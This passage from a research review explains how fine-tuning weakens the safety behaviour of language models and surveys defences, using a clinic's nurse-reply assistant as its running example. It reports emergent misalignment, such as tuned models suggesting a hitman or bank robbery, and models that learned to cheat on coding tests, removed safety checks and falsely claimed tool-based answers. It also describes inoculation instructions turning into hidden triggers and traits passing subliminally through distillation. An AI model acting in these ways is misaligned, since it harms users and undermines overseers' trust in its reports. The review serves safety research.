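L(u, s) = ½(u − 1)² − us + s²

Its slope is u − 1 − s in the u direction and 2s − u in the s direction. At the starting point (0, 0), the slopes are −1 and 0, so with a step size of 0.1 the first step moves only u, to 0.1. At (0.1, 0), the slopes are −0.9 and −0.1, so the second step moves u to 0.19 and s to 0.01. The next two steps raise s to 0.027 and then 0.049, and training eventually settles at u = 2 and s = 1.

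The term −us causes the turn, because once u is positive, raising s lowers the task loss. A developer who checked only the first gradient would see no danger. Early in training, s grows roughly as t²/2, where t is the number of steps times the step size. If the damage to safety is proportional to s², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the amount of training multiplies the damage by 16.

The paper's theorem generalises this to a model with weights θ, starting from θ*. It considers one skill at a time, such as refusing harmful requests. The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly a small movement in each direction changes the model's answers to the relevant prompts. P keeps only the part of a movement that lies in the d most sensitive directions, g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and ∇g is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. The theorem requires three conditions:

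- **Concentrated sensitivity:** F is at least λ in each of the d directions, and its values in all the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
- **A harmless start:** ‖P g(θ*)‖ ≤ ε, so the first update almost misses the sensitive directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** ‖F^½ P ∇g(θ*) g(θ*)‖ ≥ γ, so the path bends towards them.

Then, for a short time after training starts,

‖F^½ P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ (γ/2)t² − εt − O(t³)

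where O(t³) stands for an error that shrinks at least as fast as t³. A second theorem says that the damage to the skill is at least half the square of the left-hand side, minus an error that depends on the cube of the total distance moved. From the two, Springer and colleagues conclude that damage grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴.

The proof assumes that the original model's answers match the ideal ones exactly on safety prompts, although according to the paper weaker conditions would be enough. It also assumes a smooth loss and replaces separate, noisy gradient steps with a continuous path. The fourth-power law is less certain than the t² drift. The total distance moved is roughly proportional to t, so the error in the second theorem can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The law therefore needs a further argument that this error stays small.

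The experiments confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, then measured how much of each finished update lay in those directions. They did not measure the bending itself, because the second derivatives take too much computation. After full fine-tuning, the overlap between updates and sensitive directions separated most of the harmless datasets from the damaging ones, but with LoRA it did not clearly track harmfulness. Training did not always cause damage. LoRA training on school mathematics moved Llama-3.2-3B from 1.11 to 1.10 on a five-point harmfulness scale, but moved Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.63.

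In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 ordinary instructions. They measured movement along a "danger" direction, found by training the model on harmful answers, and a "safety" direction, found by preference tuning. The weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were moving fastest, then dropped below 1 as they slowed.

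Curvature could explain this delay, but so could a simple threshold beyond which refusals fail. The danger direction was derived from SFT, and the harmless training also used SFT, so some of the movement towards "danger" may be common to any SFT. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, found most of the damage within 10 steps, which a large initial change would explain at least as well as gradual curvature.

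### What the training data contribute

Fine-tuning data may be more likely to weaken a model's safety training if they resemble the data used in that training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this by building their own chat models from the base version of Llama-2-7B. They trained them on safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the later task, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or conversation summaries. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

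| Later task and number of safety examples | Similar | Random | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, 5,000 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| General instructions, 1,000 | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| Summaries, 5,000 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| Summaries, 1,000 | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |

Dissimilar safety data did better than similar data in every row, by 3 to 7 points. But in the second row the random examples did worst, when similarity alone would have put them in the middle. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. With the full set of about 7,700 examples, the rates were 32.3 percent after training on general instructions and 29.7 percent after training on summaries, lower than with any of the subsets.

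The format of the answers may also matter. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) found that lists and mathematics were common among the harmless examples that weakened safety most, and Hsiung and colleagues found list-format examples especially damaging. One plausible reason is that such answers start immediately with "1." or a number, and harmful instructions are often written as numbered steps. A clinic whose file consists mostly of numbered instructions therefore has reason to test its tuned model more thoroughly, though a file without lists can still weaken safety.

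Guo and colleagues found that filtering the training data can reduce the loss of safety but may not prevent it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples chosen because their gradients conflicted least with safety. The model's harmful compliance rate still rose from 6.2 percent to 52.7 or 66.7 percent, depending on how they measured conflict. With random examples, it rose to 76.2 percent. The chosen examples may still conflict slightly with safety, so the experiment does not rule out conflict as a cause.

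Fine-tuning may also weaken safety training by teaching the model to comply with any request, because nearly all the examples show a full answer rather than a refusal. The stronger support for compliant words that Guo and colleagues saw inside their model fits this explanation. But it cannot fully explain the damage, because Hawkins and colleagues found that nearly identical harmless data made Gemma more compliant with harmful requests and a small Qwen model less compliant.

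### Learning rate, batch size and prompts

Developers may be able to avoid some of this damage by training differently. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss of safety often comes from poor training settings and is not an unavoidable result of learning a new task. The warm-up experiment is good evidence for this, because the model summarised just as well with the warm-up as without it.

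Lowering the learning rate throughout training may preserve safety behaviour at the expense of learning the task. In *DataRx* (2026), raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 made Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models lose much more of their safety behaviour on most tasks, but it usually improved task accuracy too. The models trained at the lower rate may therefore have stayed safer simply because they learned less. Mistral, which had the weakest safety behaviour before fine-tuning, lost a good deal of it even at the lower rate.

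Batch size affects both the number of training steps and how noisy they are. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness tended to peak at batches of 10 to 20 examples. The researchers had selected harmless examples for their effect on safety, so the same range may not apply to a clinic's ordinary training data.

Harsh training settings may also explain part of the loss of safety that Guo and colleagues observed. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples raised its harmful compliance rate to 75.4 percent, but also cut its score on a general knowledge test from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. A developer who saw such a fall would probably reject the model. After LoRA training on the same examples, the harmful compliance rate was 2.4 percent and the knowledge score was 68.2 percent. With 5,000 examples, however, LoRA's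 harmful compliance rate reached 44.8 percent while its knowledge score fell only to 65.3 percent, so a general loss of ability cannot explain all of the lost safety.

The prompt used in training can also affect how much safety training is weakened. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, studied prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message and may include safety instructions. They trained Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on tasks that included mathematics and medical conversations. Unsafe behaviour rose much less when they left the safety instructions out during training and added them only in use. This may be because the model had not learned to answer every request that followed those instructions.

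### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations could describe different parts of the same process. For example, the nurses' replies start abruptly, which produces large gradients on the opening tokens. The learning rate determines how far the weights move, and because refusals share those weights, their openings change too. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combines data similarity, overlap between contexts and the shape of the safety loss in a single theory. A change in the model's "persona" is another possible explanation when training on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general.

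Researchers disagree about whether harmless training affects the sensitive directions immediately or only after its path bends, and whether developers can avoid the damage without the model learning less. One experiment could address both questions by training copies of one model on the same harmless answers and saving the weights after every step. Some copies would get the answers with the model's usual opening phrases added, some would get them as plain text without requests, and some would take smaller training steps. The researchers would compare copies that had reached the same task accuracy and check a sample of the answers by hand. They would have to match the plain-text copies by how far the weights had moved instead, because those copies would not be learning to respond to requests.

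| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Shallow alignment | Adding the usual opening phrases prevents most of the damage |
| Shared directions | The first gradient already overlaps with the sensitive directions, and movement along them grows in proportion to t |
| Curvature | The first gradient misses the sensitive directions, and movement along them grows in proportion to t² |
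| General push towards compliance | The same answers do much less damage without the requests |
| Training settings | Smaller steps reach the same accuracy with much less damage |

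## When narrow training changes behaviour everywhere

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests does harm mainly when someone makes one. Some fine-tuned models also give harmful advice in reply to innocent questions unrelated to their training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. If the clinic's assistant had this fault, it might suggest that a patient who mentioned feeling bored try the expired pills in her medicine cabinet.

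### Insecure code and the teaching control

Jan Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident and reported it in February 2025. *Nature* published a fuller account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, and suggested hiring a hitman when a user said they had had enough of their husband. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

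A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. According to the paper's supplementary information, the researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the remaining answers as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1 and almost zero for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

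Betley and colleagues also compared these models with ones trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions. The compliant models usually accepted the harmful requests but gave harmless answers to innocent questions. Testing a model only with harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

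Two other controls changed the training data. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the original insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither caused broad misalignment. The answers in the second control were identical to those that had caused the problem, so the flawed code cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply. Insecure code suggests malice when it is slipped into someone's program, but not when a teacher has asked for it as an example.

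*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for explaining the effect through training data and generalisation, without attributing human motives to models. The idea of implied intent can be put that way. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's answers are a mixture of what a malicious character and a helpful one would write:

p(answer | request) = w · p_malicious + (1 − w) · p_helpful

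Suppose the malicious character would write a piece of flawed code with probability 0.8 and the helpful one with probability 0.05. Raising w, the weight on the malicious character, from 0.01 to 0.5 cuts the loss from 2.86 to 0.86. Training therefore raises w, which affects answers on every subject. If a teacher has asked for the flaw, both characters would write it with probability 0.8. Changing w then has no effect on the loss, so minimising the loss does not require raising w.

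Later work found that the teaching version was more harmful than it had seemed. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the same questions were surrounded by text about preparing class materials, the rate rose to 7.1 percent. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o models trained on the teaching version reached only 0.3 percent. GPT-4.1 had still learned the bad behaviour, but the stated purpose had mostly confined it to prompts like those used in training.

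### Bad advice, bad rewards and odd tastes

Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. Betley and colleagues summarise experiments from 2025 in which Turner and colleagues trained chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers were misaligned, and in two of the three model families the rate rose with model size.

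Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Training on wrong answers in any one of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and a person checking the training data is more likely to miss them.

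The team got a similar result when they used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model. They used a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and found significant misalignment in many of the fields they tried. A version without safety training became more misaligned than the standard one. The grader supplied only a score, so the model could not have learned the broad change by copying example answers. The researchers suggest that training drew on something already present in the model.

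Cheating had a less dramatic effect. A model from the o3-mini family that learned to cheat on about 80 percent of programming tasks scored zero on the main misalignment test. But it was more likely to remove safety checks and to claim to have answers that required tools it lacked. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which used different tests, misalignment rose clearly once models began to cheat.

Training data does not have to be harmful to cause misalignment. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that 5.9 percent of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unusual tastes in art and music. An earlier study found a similar rate, 4.0 percent, after training on insecure code. Liking out-of-tune recorder solos, for example, does not imply malice, so the intent implied by the data does not obviously explain this case.

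### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for what the training had changed inside GPT-4o. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, 2.1 million in this case, of which only a few are active at a time. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad data, then tested each one by adding it to the original model's internal state as it generated text, a method called steering.

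The team concentrated on the ten features with the strongest effects. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary web text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others were linked to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Some reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to write in the voices of many characters, including villains. Training on bad advice then strengthens the villains, because a model writing as a villain is more likely to produce that advice.

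Steering is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed as a result. However, they had selected the features for their effect on the same test questions, and different kinds of bad data activated different combinations of features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), steering single features in open-weight models also caused misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in normal models and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. When the team searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

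If training has mostly strengthened a character the model already had, a little further training might weaken it again. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent. Training it instead on correct but unrelated health advice for the same number of steps reduced the score to 0.5 percent.

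Two later studies cast doubt on how complete such repairs are. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that the rapid recovery largely disappeared after controlling for the length of the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat. It then passed the usual test, but when a prompt asked for answers as a Python string, 0.41 percent were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. This rate is low, but it shows that passing the usual test does not prove the misalignment is gone.

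### Inoculation prompting

When flawed data also teaches a model something useful, developers can use inoculation prompting to keep the useful part. They tell the model to show the unwanted behaviour by adding an instruction to the training prompts, then leave that instruction out when the model is in use.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English, often in capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's general habits. In the mixture above, the instruction raises p_helpful, as the teacher's request did, so there is little to gain from raising w.

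The team then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data that cause emergent misalignment. The broad misalignment almost disappeared, even with the data about unpopular tastes. But the models learned the narrow behaviour, so those trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

A different instruction can reduce the narrow behaviour itself. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. When the model was trained with an instruction to write code that passed only that test, it cheated less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained without the instruction.

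The method depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions generally protected better when they made the original model misbehave more, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. This is a problem for models with strong safety training, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour at all. To write a specific instruction, the developer also has to know what is wrong with the data.

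Another danger is that the instruction becomes a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as the name of his favourite composer, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The model said "Hitler" 31 percent of the time when asked its name in the format of the 90 answers. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models gave the name nearly every time when the prompt included that instruction and almost never when it didn't. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, often produced the name.

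Training a model on its own answers reduced this problem in one case but did not remove it. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they later used that prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6 percent of the model's answers were misaligned if the training answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, and 21.6 percent if the training answers came from a Qwen model. A clinic that inoculates its training data should therefore test the model with variations on its usual prompt.

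### Subliminal learning

Removing every bad example from the training text may not be enough if another model wrote the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

- Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
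- Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
- Train a student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
- Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the cat far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably when teacher and student were the same GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 model, but not when they started from different weights.

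Their theoretical explanation relies on the shared starting point. In a simplified version, both models start from weights θ₀, and training has moved the teacher by a small amount δ. Let J record how the outputs on number prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ, and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

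δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore cannot move in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about, and usually moves partly in the same direction. If the student starts from different weights, J differs between the two models and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, so it does not directly explain the experiments in which a prompt gave the teacher its trait.

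Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, vanished with full fine-tuning and depended on the prompt. One Qwen student model named the wolf in 50.4 percent of answers with the system prompt from its training and in 12.9 percent with no system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9 percent. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new fine-tuning tasks tested, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found it even with full fine-tuning.

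They also found transfer between different models, though it was much weaker. They worked with Pythia, a family of small research models, most with 160 million weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students preferred the target animal more than any comparison student did, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19 percent did, by a median of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models.

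Reading or filtering the teacher's text therefore cannot rule out passing on an unwanted trait in distillation. The risk is greatest when the teacher is a tuned copy of the student, so a clinic that has another company's large model write its 5,000 replies faces less risk. On-policy distillation needs particular care because the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it, so there is no teacher's text to inspect. In the Pythia experiments, this method passed on preferences more consistently than number lists did, and with less training. A developer should therefore test the teacher for unwanted behaviour before using it, as well as checking its answers.

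### How much bad data it takes

In nearly all these experiments, researchers deliberately made the data bad. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) collects 41 data sets reported to cause emergent misalignment, on subjects from clinical advice to sport, so the effect is clearly not limited to code. But a clinic's training file contains occasional mistakes by busy nurses, not thousands of consistently harmful replies.

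In the closest test of accidental errors, reported in an appendix, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code from real projects and on people's wrong answers to mathematics problems. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but mainly after they had become incoherent. Versions that were incoherent less than 5 percent of the time gave misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time. Flawed human data did little more damage than good human data, and the toxic persona feature was hardly active. This may be because honest mistakes do not resemble the work of a malicious character.

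The same team mixed correct and deliberately wrong answers in training sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but code required 75 percent. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5 percent, when the model's answers did not yet show any misalignment.

Other tests of mixed data give no single threshold:

- *Activation Oracles* (2025) used half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one of six models became clearly misaligned, at 18 percent.
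- Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures in four fields. Their charts show noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75 percent of the data were wrong, and none for code. Their conclusion, that 10 percent is enough for a dramatic fall in safety, contradicts those charts.
- Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, added bad examples to real training data at 10, 25 and 50 percent, alongside wholly bad and wholly clean sets. Across the test cases from all these sets, a given kind of misbehaviour rose significantly about 22 percent of the time, as measured by multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did no better than chance at predicting which cases these would be from a sample of the data.

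These thresholds may be too reassuring, because most of the tests used ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat, then tested them with ordinary prompts and with a prompt that asked for answers as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
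| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment appeared with the code-like prompt even when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code. In another experiment, 20 percent of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

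For a clinic, scattered mistakes are therefore probably less dangerous than a consistent fault in one kind of reply. If one member of staff had routinely told patients with chest pain not to bother the doctor, those replies could affect how the model answers similar messages, even if they were a small share of the file. The clinic should remove such replies and also test the tuned model with innocent questions that mention chest pain, in the same format as its real messages.

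## Methods for keeping alignment through fine-tuning

One way to protect a model's alignment is to remove bad replies from the training file. Other methods change the model before fine-tuning, change how the training runs, or repair the weights afterwards. A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can choose the training examples and test the result, but most of the other methods require access to the weights.

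### Screening the training data

Ordinary content filters look for harmful text, so they can miss harmless examples that weaken refusals. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, instead score each example by how far it would push the model towards compliance. They take 100 harmful requests, pair each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and average the model's internal state at one layer over the tokens of each answer. Subtracting the average for refusals from the average for harmful answers gives a "compliance direction", v. The score of a training example is

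s = (h_example − h_model) · v

where h_example is the model's average internal state on the training answer, and h_model is an estimate of its state for the answer it would have written itself. A high score means that the training answer is more compliant than the model's own.

The researchers removed the highest-scoring fifth of 10,000 Alpaca examples and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. The model had complied with 11.0 percent of the harmful requests in one test set before any training. This rose to 61.8 percent after training on all the examples, but only to 32.5 percent after training on the filtered set. GradSafe, an older method, also removed a fifth of the examples but reduced the rate only to 58.3 percent, so the smaller training set cannot explain the improvement. Scoring the examples took half an hour on one chip.

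The filter helped much less when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Dolly, another set of general instructions. Harmful compliance fell from 79 to 60 percent, still far above the original model's 12.8 percent. The tests measured only safety, and the filter might remove useful examples. Long answers to open questions tended to score high, while classification and fact extraction scored low. Nurses' replies are answers to open questions, so the clinic could lose the examples it most wants the model to learn from.

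Medical training data can also be less safe than it looks. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rate 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors for risks such as overconfident diagnosis. Only 27.7 percent received one of the two safest marks on a five-point scale. The model then rewrote 45,000 of the replies, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewritten ones, which would take more than 400 hours at one minute each.

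The team used the reviewed replies to choose the best 20,000 of another 25,000 examples. After training on these, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe answers to 69.3 percent of patients' questions in a test, compared with 57.3 percent after training on all 25,000. Its medical score also improved. But removing 5,000 examples at random raised the share of safe answers to 62.9 percent, so almost half of the gain did not depend on which examples were removed. Where flawed examples also teach something useful, inoculation prompting is an alternative to deleting them.

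### Preparing the model beforehand

A model's original developer can try to make refusals harder to disturb before anyone fine-tunes it. Vaccine, a method from 2024, does this by disturbing the model's internal state during safety training:

minimise over θ: max L_safety(θ, ε), for disturbances ε no larger than ρ

For each batch, the software finds the disturbance to the model's internal state that most increases the loss on safe answers, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives those answers anyway. This is meant to keep the model refusing when later fine-tuning shifts its internal state. Finding the disturbance takes an extra pass through the model, which roughly doubles the computation for each step.

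*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that Vaccine can instead make a fine-tuned model more likely to comply with harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmless medical data, a model with Vaccine complied with 99 percent of these requests, compared with 14 percent for one without protection and 4.5 percent before fine-tuning. For financial data, the figures were 94 percent with Vaccine and 81 percent without.

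According to the paper, Vaccine went wrong because it based its disturbances on the task loss and, with no harmful examples in the data, these disturbances pushed the model's internal state towards harmful behaviour. This could happen if, when the training data consists of helpful answers to patients, the disturbance that raises the loss most is one that makes the model refuse. Training would then teach the model to answer despite an internal push towards refusal. If so, the problem comes from using Vaccine at the wrong stage. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that act during safety training, before a customer's fine-tuning.

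It is unclear whether the 99 percent result would hold for other models and settings. Seth and colleagues, whose SafeTune software runs many protections through the same tests, also apply Vaccine during fine-tuning. They report refusal rates of 89 to 95 percent in four cases, compared with 14 to 78 percent without protection. However, they report Vaccine and SafeGrad, which removes the part of each gradient step that conflicts with safety, under one label, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the finding about Vaccine alone.

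The two papers agree more closely on SAP, which disturbs the model's internal state using a detector trained on harmful examples. In the workshop paper, SAP raised harmful compliance in medicine from 14 to 21.5 percent and lowered it in finance from 81 to 73.5 percent. Seth and colleagues list SAP among seven training-time protections that barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not transfer between model families. TAR, designed to make safeguards hard to remove, is another of the seven.

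### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest change to training is to add examples of safe answers to harmful requests, so that some gradient steps reinforce refusals. At 1 percent of the data, the clinic needs about 45 examples for its 4,500 replies, which adds negligible computation. But the choice of examples matters a great deal. *DataRx* reports how often, on average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests after training on each of seven ordinary tasks, with 1 percent safety data from one of two public collections.

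| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Chosen at random | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Longest answers | 50.2% | 53.7% |
| Chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Random examples from BeaverTails almost tripled the rate. The researchers attribute this to noise in the collection, which contains harmful answers as well as safe ones. DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests, which alone removes much of the danger. But two other methods with the same restriction reached only 27.9 and 31.1 percent on BeaverTails, so the choice of refusals also matters.

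DataRx favours requests for which the collection's answer is much closer to a refusal than the model's own. A clinic can approximate this by giving the model harmful requests and using the ones it answers. In a separate test, refusals of requests the models had answered protected all three models better than refusals of requests they already turned down.

Adding refusals has limits. Mistral-7B, whose safety behaviour was already weak, still complied with 30 percent of harmful requests after training with the best Aegis examples. Models that scored better on safety also generally refused more harmless requests, but accuracy on the seven tasks mostly changed by no more than about 2 points.

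Safety examples don't have to be refusals. Shi and colleagues mixed ordinary medical replies with safer versions of the same replies, varying the proportions of the two while keeping the amount of training fixed. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Share of safer replies in training | Safe answers to patients | Medical score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 19.9 |
| 50% | 55.6% | 21.3 |
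| 100% | 74.7% | 19.8 |

Adding safer replies improved both the safety and medical scores until they made up half of the training data. Beyond that, the model became safer but its medical score fell, probably because it was trained on less of the broader medical data. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

### Keeping the model close to the original

Training can also include a penalty for moving away from the original model:

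L = L_task + β D(p_original ‖ p_θ)

Here D is the KL divergence between the two models' token probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An older method, elastic weight consolidation, instead penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier behaviour. In the workshop paper's tests, it lowered harmful compliance only slightly, from 14 to 9.5 percent in medicine and from 81 to 78.5 percent in finance.

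*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* combines a KL penalty with Vaccine's idea of disturbing the model. The method searches for the disturbance that moves the model's outputs furthest from those of a frozen copy of the original, then trains the model to stay close to the copy despite the disturbance. With an added penalty on changes to the most vulnerable layers, harmful compliance was 4.0 percent in medicine, 2.0 in finance and 2.5 in coding, all below the original model's 4.5. The model also solved 78 percent of a set of programming problems, compared with 72 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

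This protection requires extra memory for the frozen copy and extra passes through the model at each step. The evidence so far comes from its designers, which is a reason for caution because other protections have fared poorly in outside tests. A penalty computed only on the clinic's own prompts also does not directly limit how the model answers a poisoner.

A less demanding option is to penalise changes only in the first few tokens of an answer, where safety training seems to have its greatest effect. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this idea. When they trained models on the examples their method rated most dangerous, the answers to harmful requests changed most in their opening tokens. But in the Alpaca test, harmful compliance was 52.0 percent with a filter based on the first ten tokens of each training example, compared with 32.5 percent with DataShield, so later tokens seem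 to matter too. Qi and colleagues' own tests of such a penalty gave mixed results.

### Repairing a clinical assistant

If fine-tuning has already damaged a model's safety, a developer can try to restore it by merging the model with a safe one. Seth and colleagues did this with their clinical assistant, which had lost many of its refusals after training on medical consultations. They compared three methods, none of which requires retraining.

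Task arithmetic starts with a second copy of the original model that has had extra safety training. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights gives a safety vector, and the repair adds a fraction of it to the assistant:

W_repaired = W_tuned + α (W_safe − W_original)

Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the original model, rose to 0.60 with the extra safety training and fell to 0.45 with the medical training. The safety vector for this weight is 0.10, so the repaired weight is 0.47 if α is 0.2 and 0.55 if α is 1.

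RESTA also adds a safety vector. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) constructs the vector by subtracting a deliberately unsafe copy from the original model. SafeMerge works layer by layer, changing a layer according to how well it still lines up with the supposed safety directions. The table shows each method's result at a strength chosen for this model, followed by an early attempt with task arithmetic at full strength.

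| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam accuracy | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
| After medical training | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Task arithmetic, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 s |
| RESTA, α = 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 s |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 s |
| Task arithmetic, full strength | 13.5% | – | 20.7% | – |

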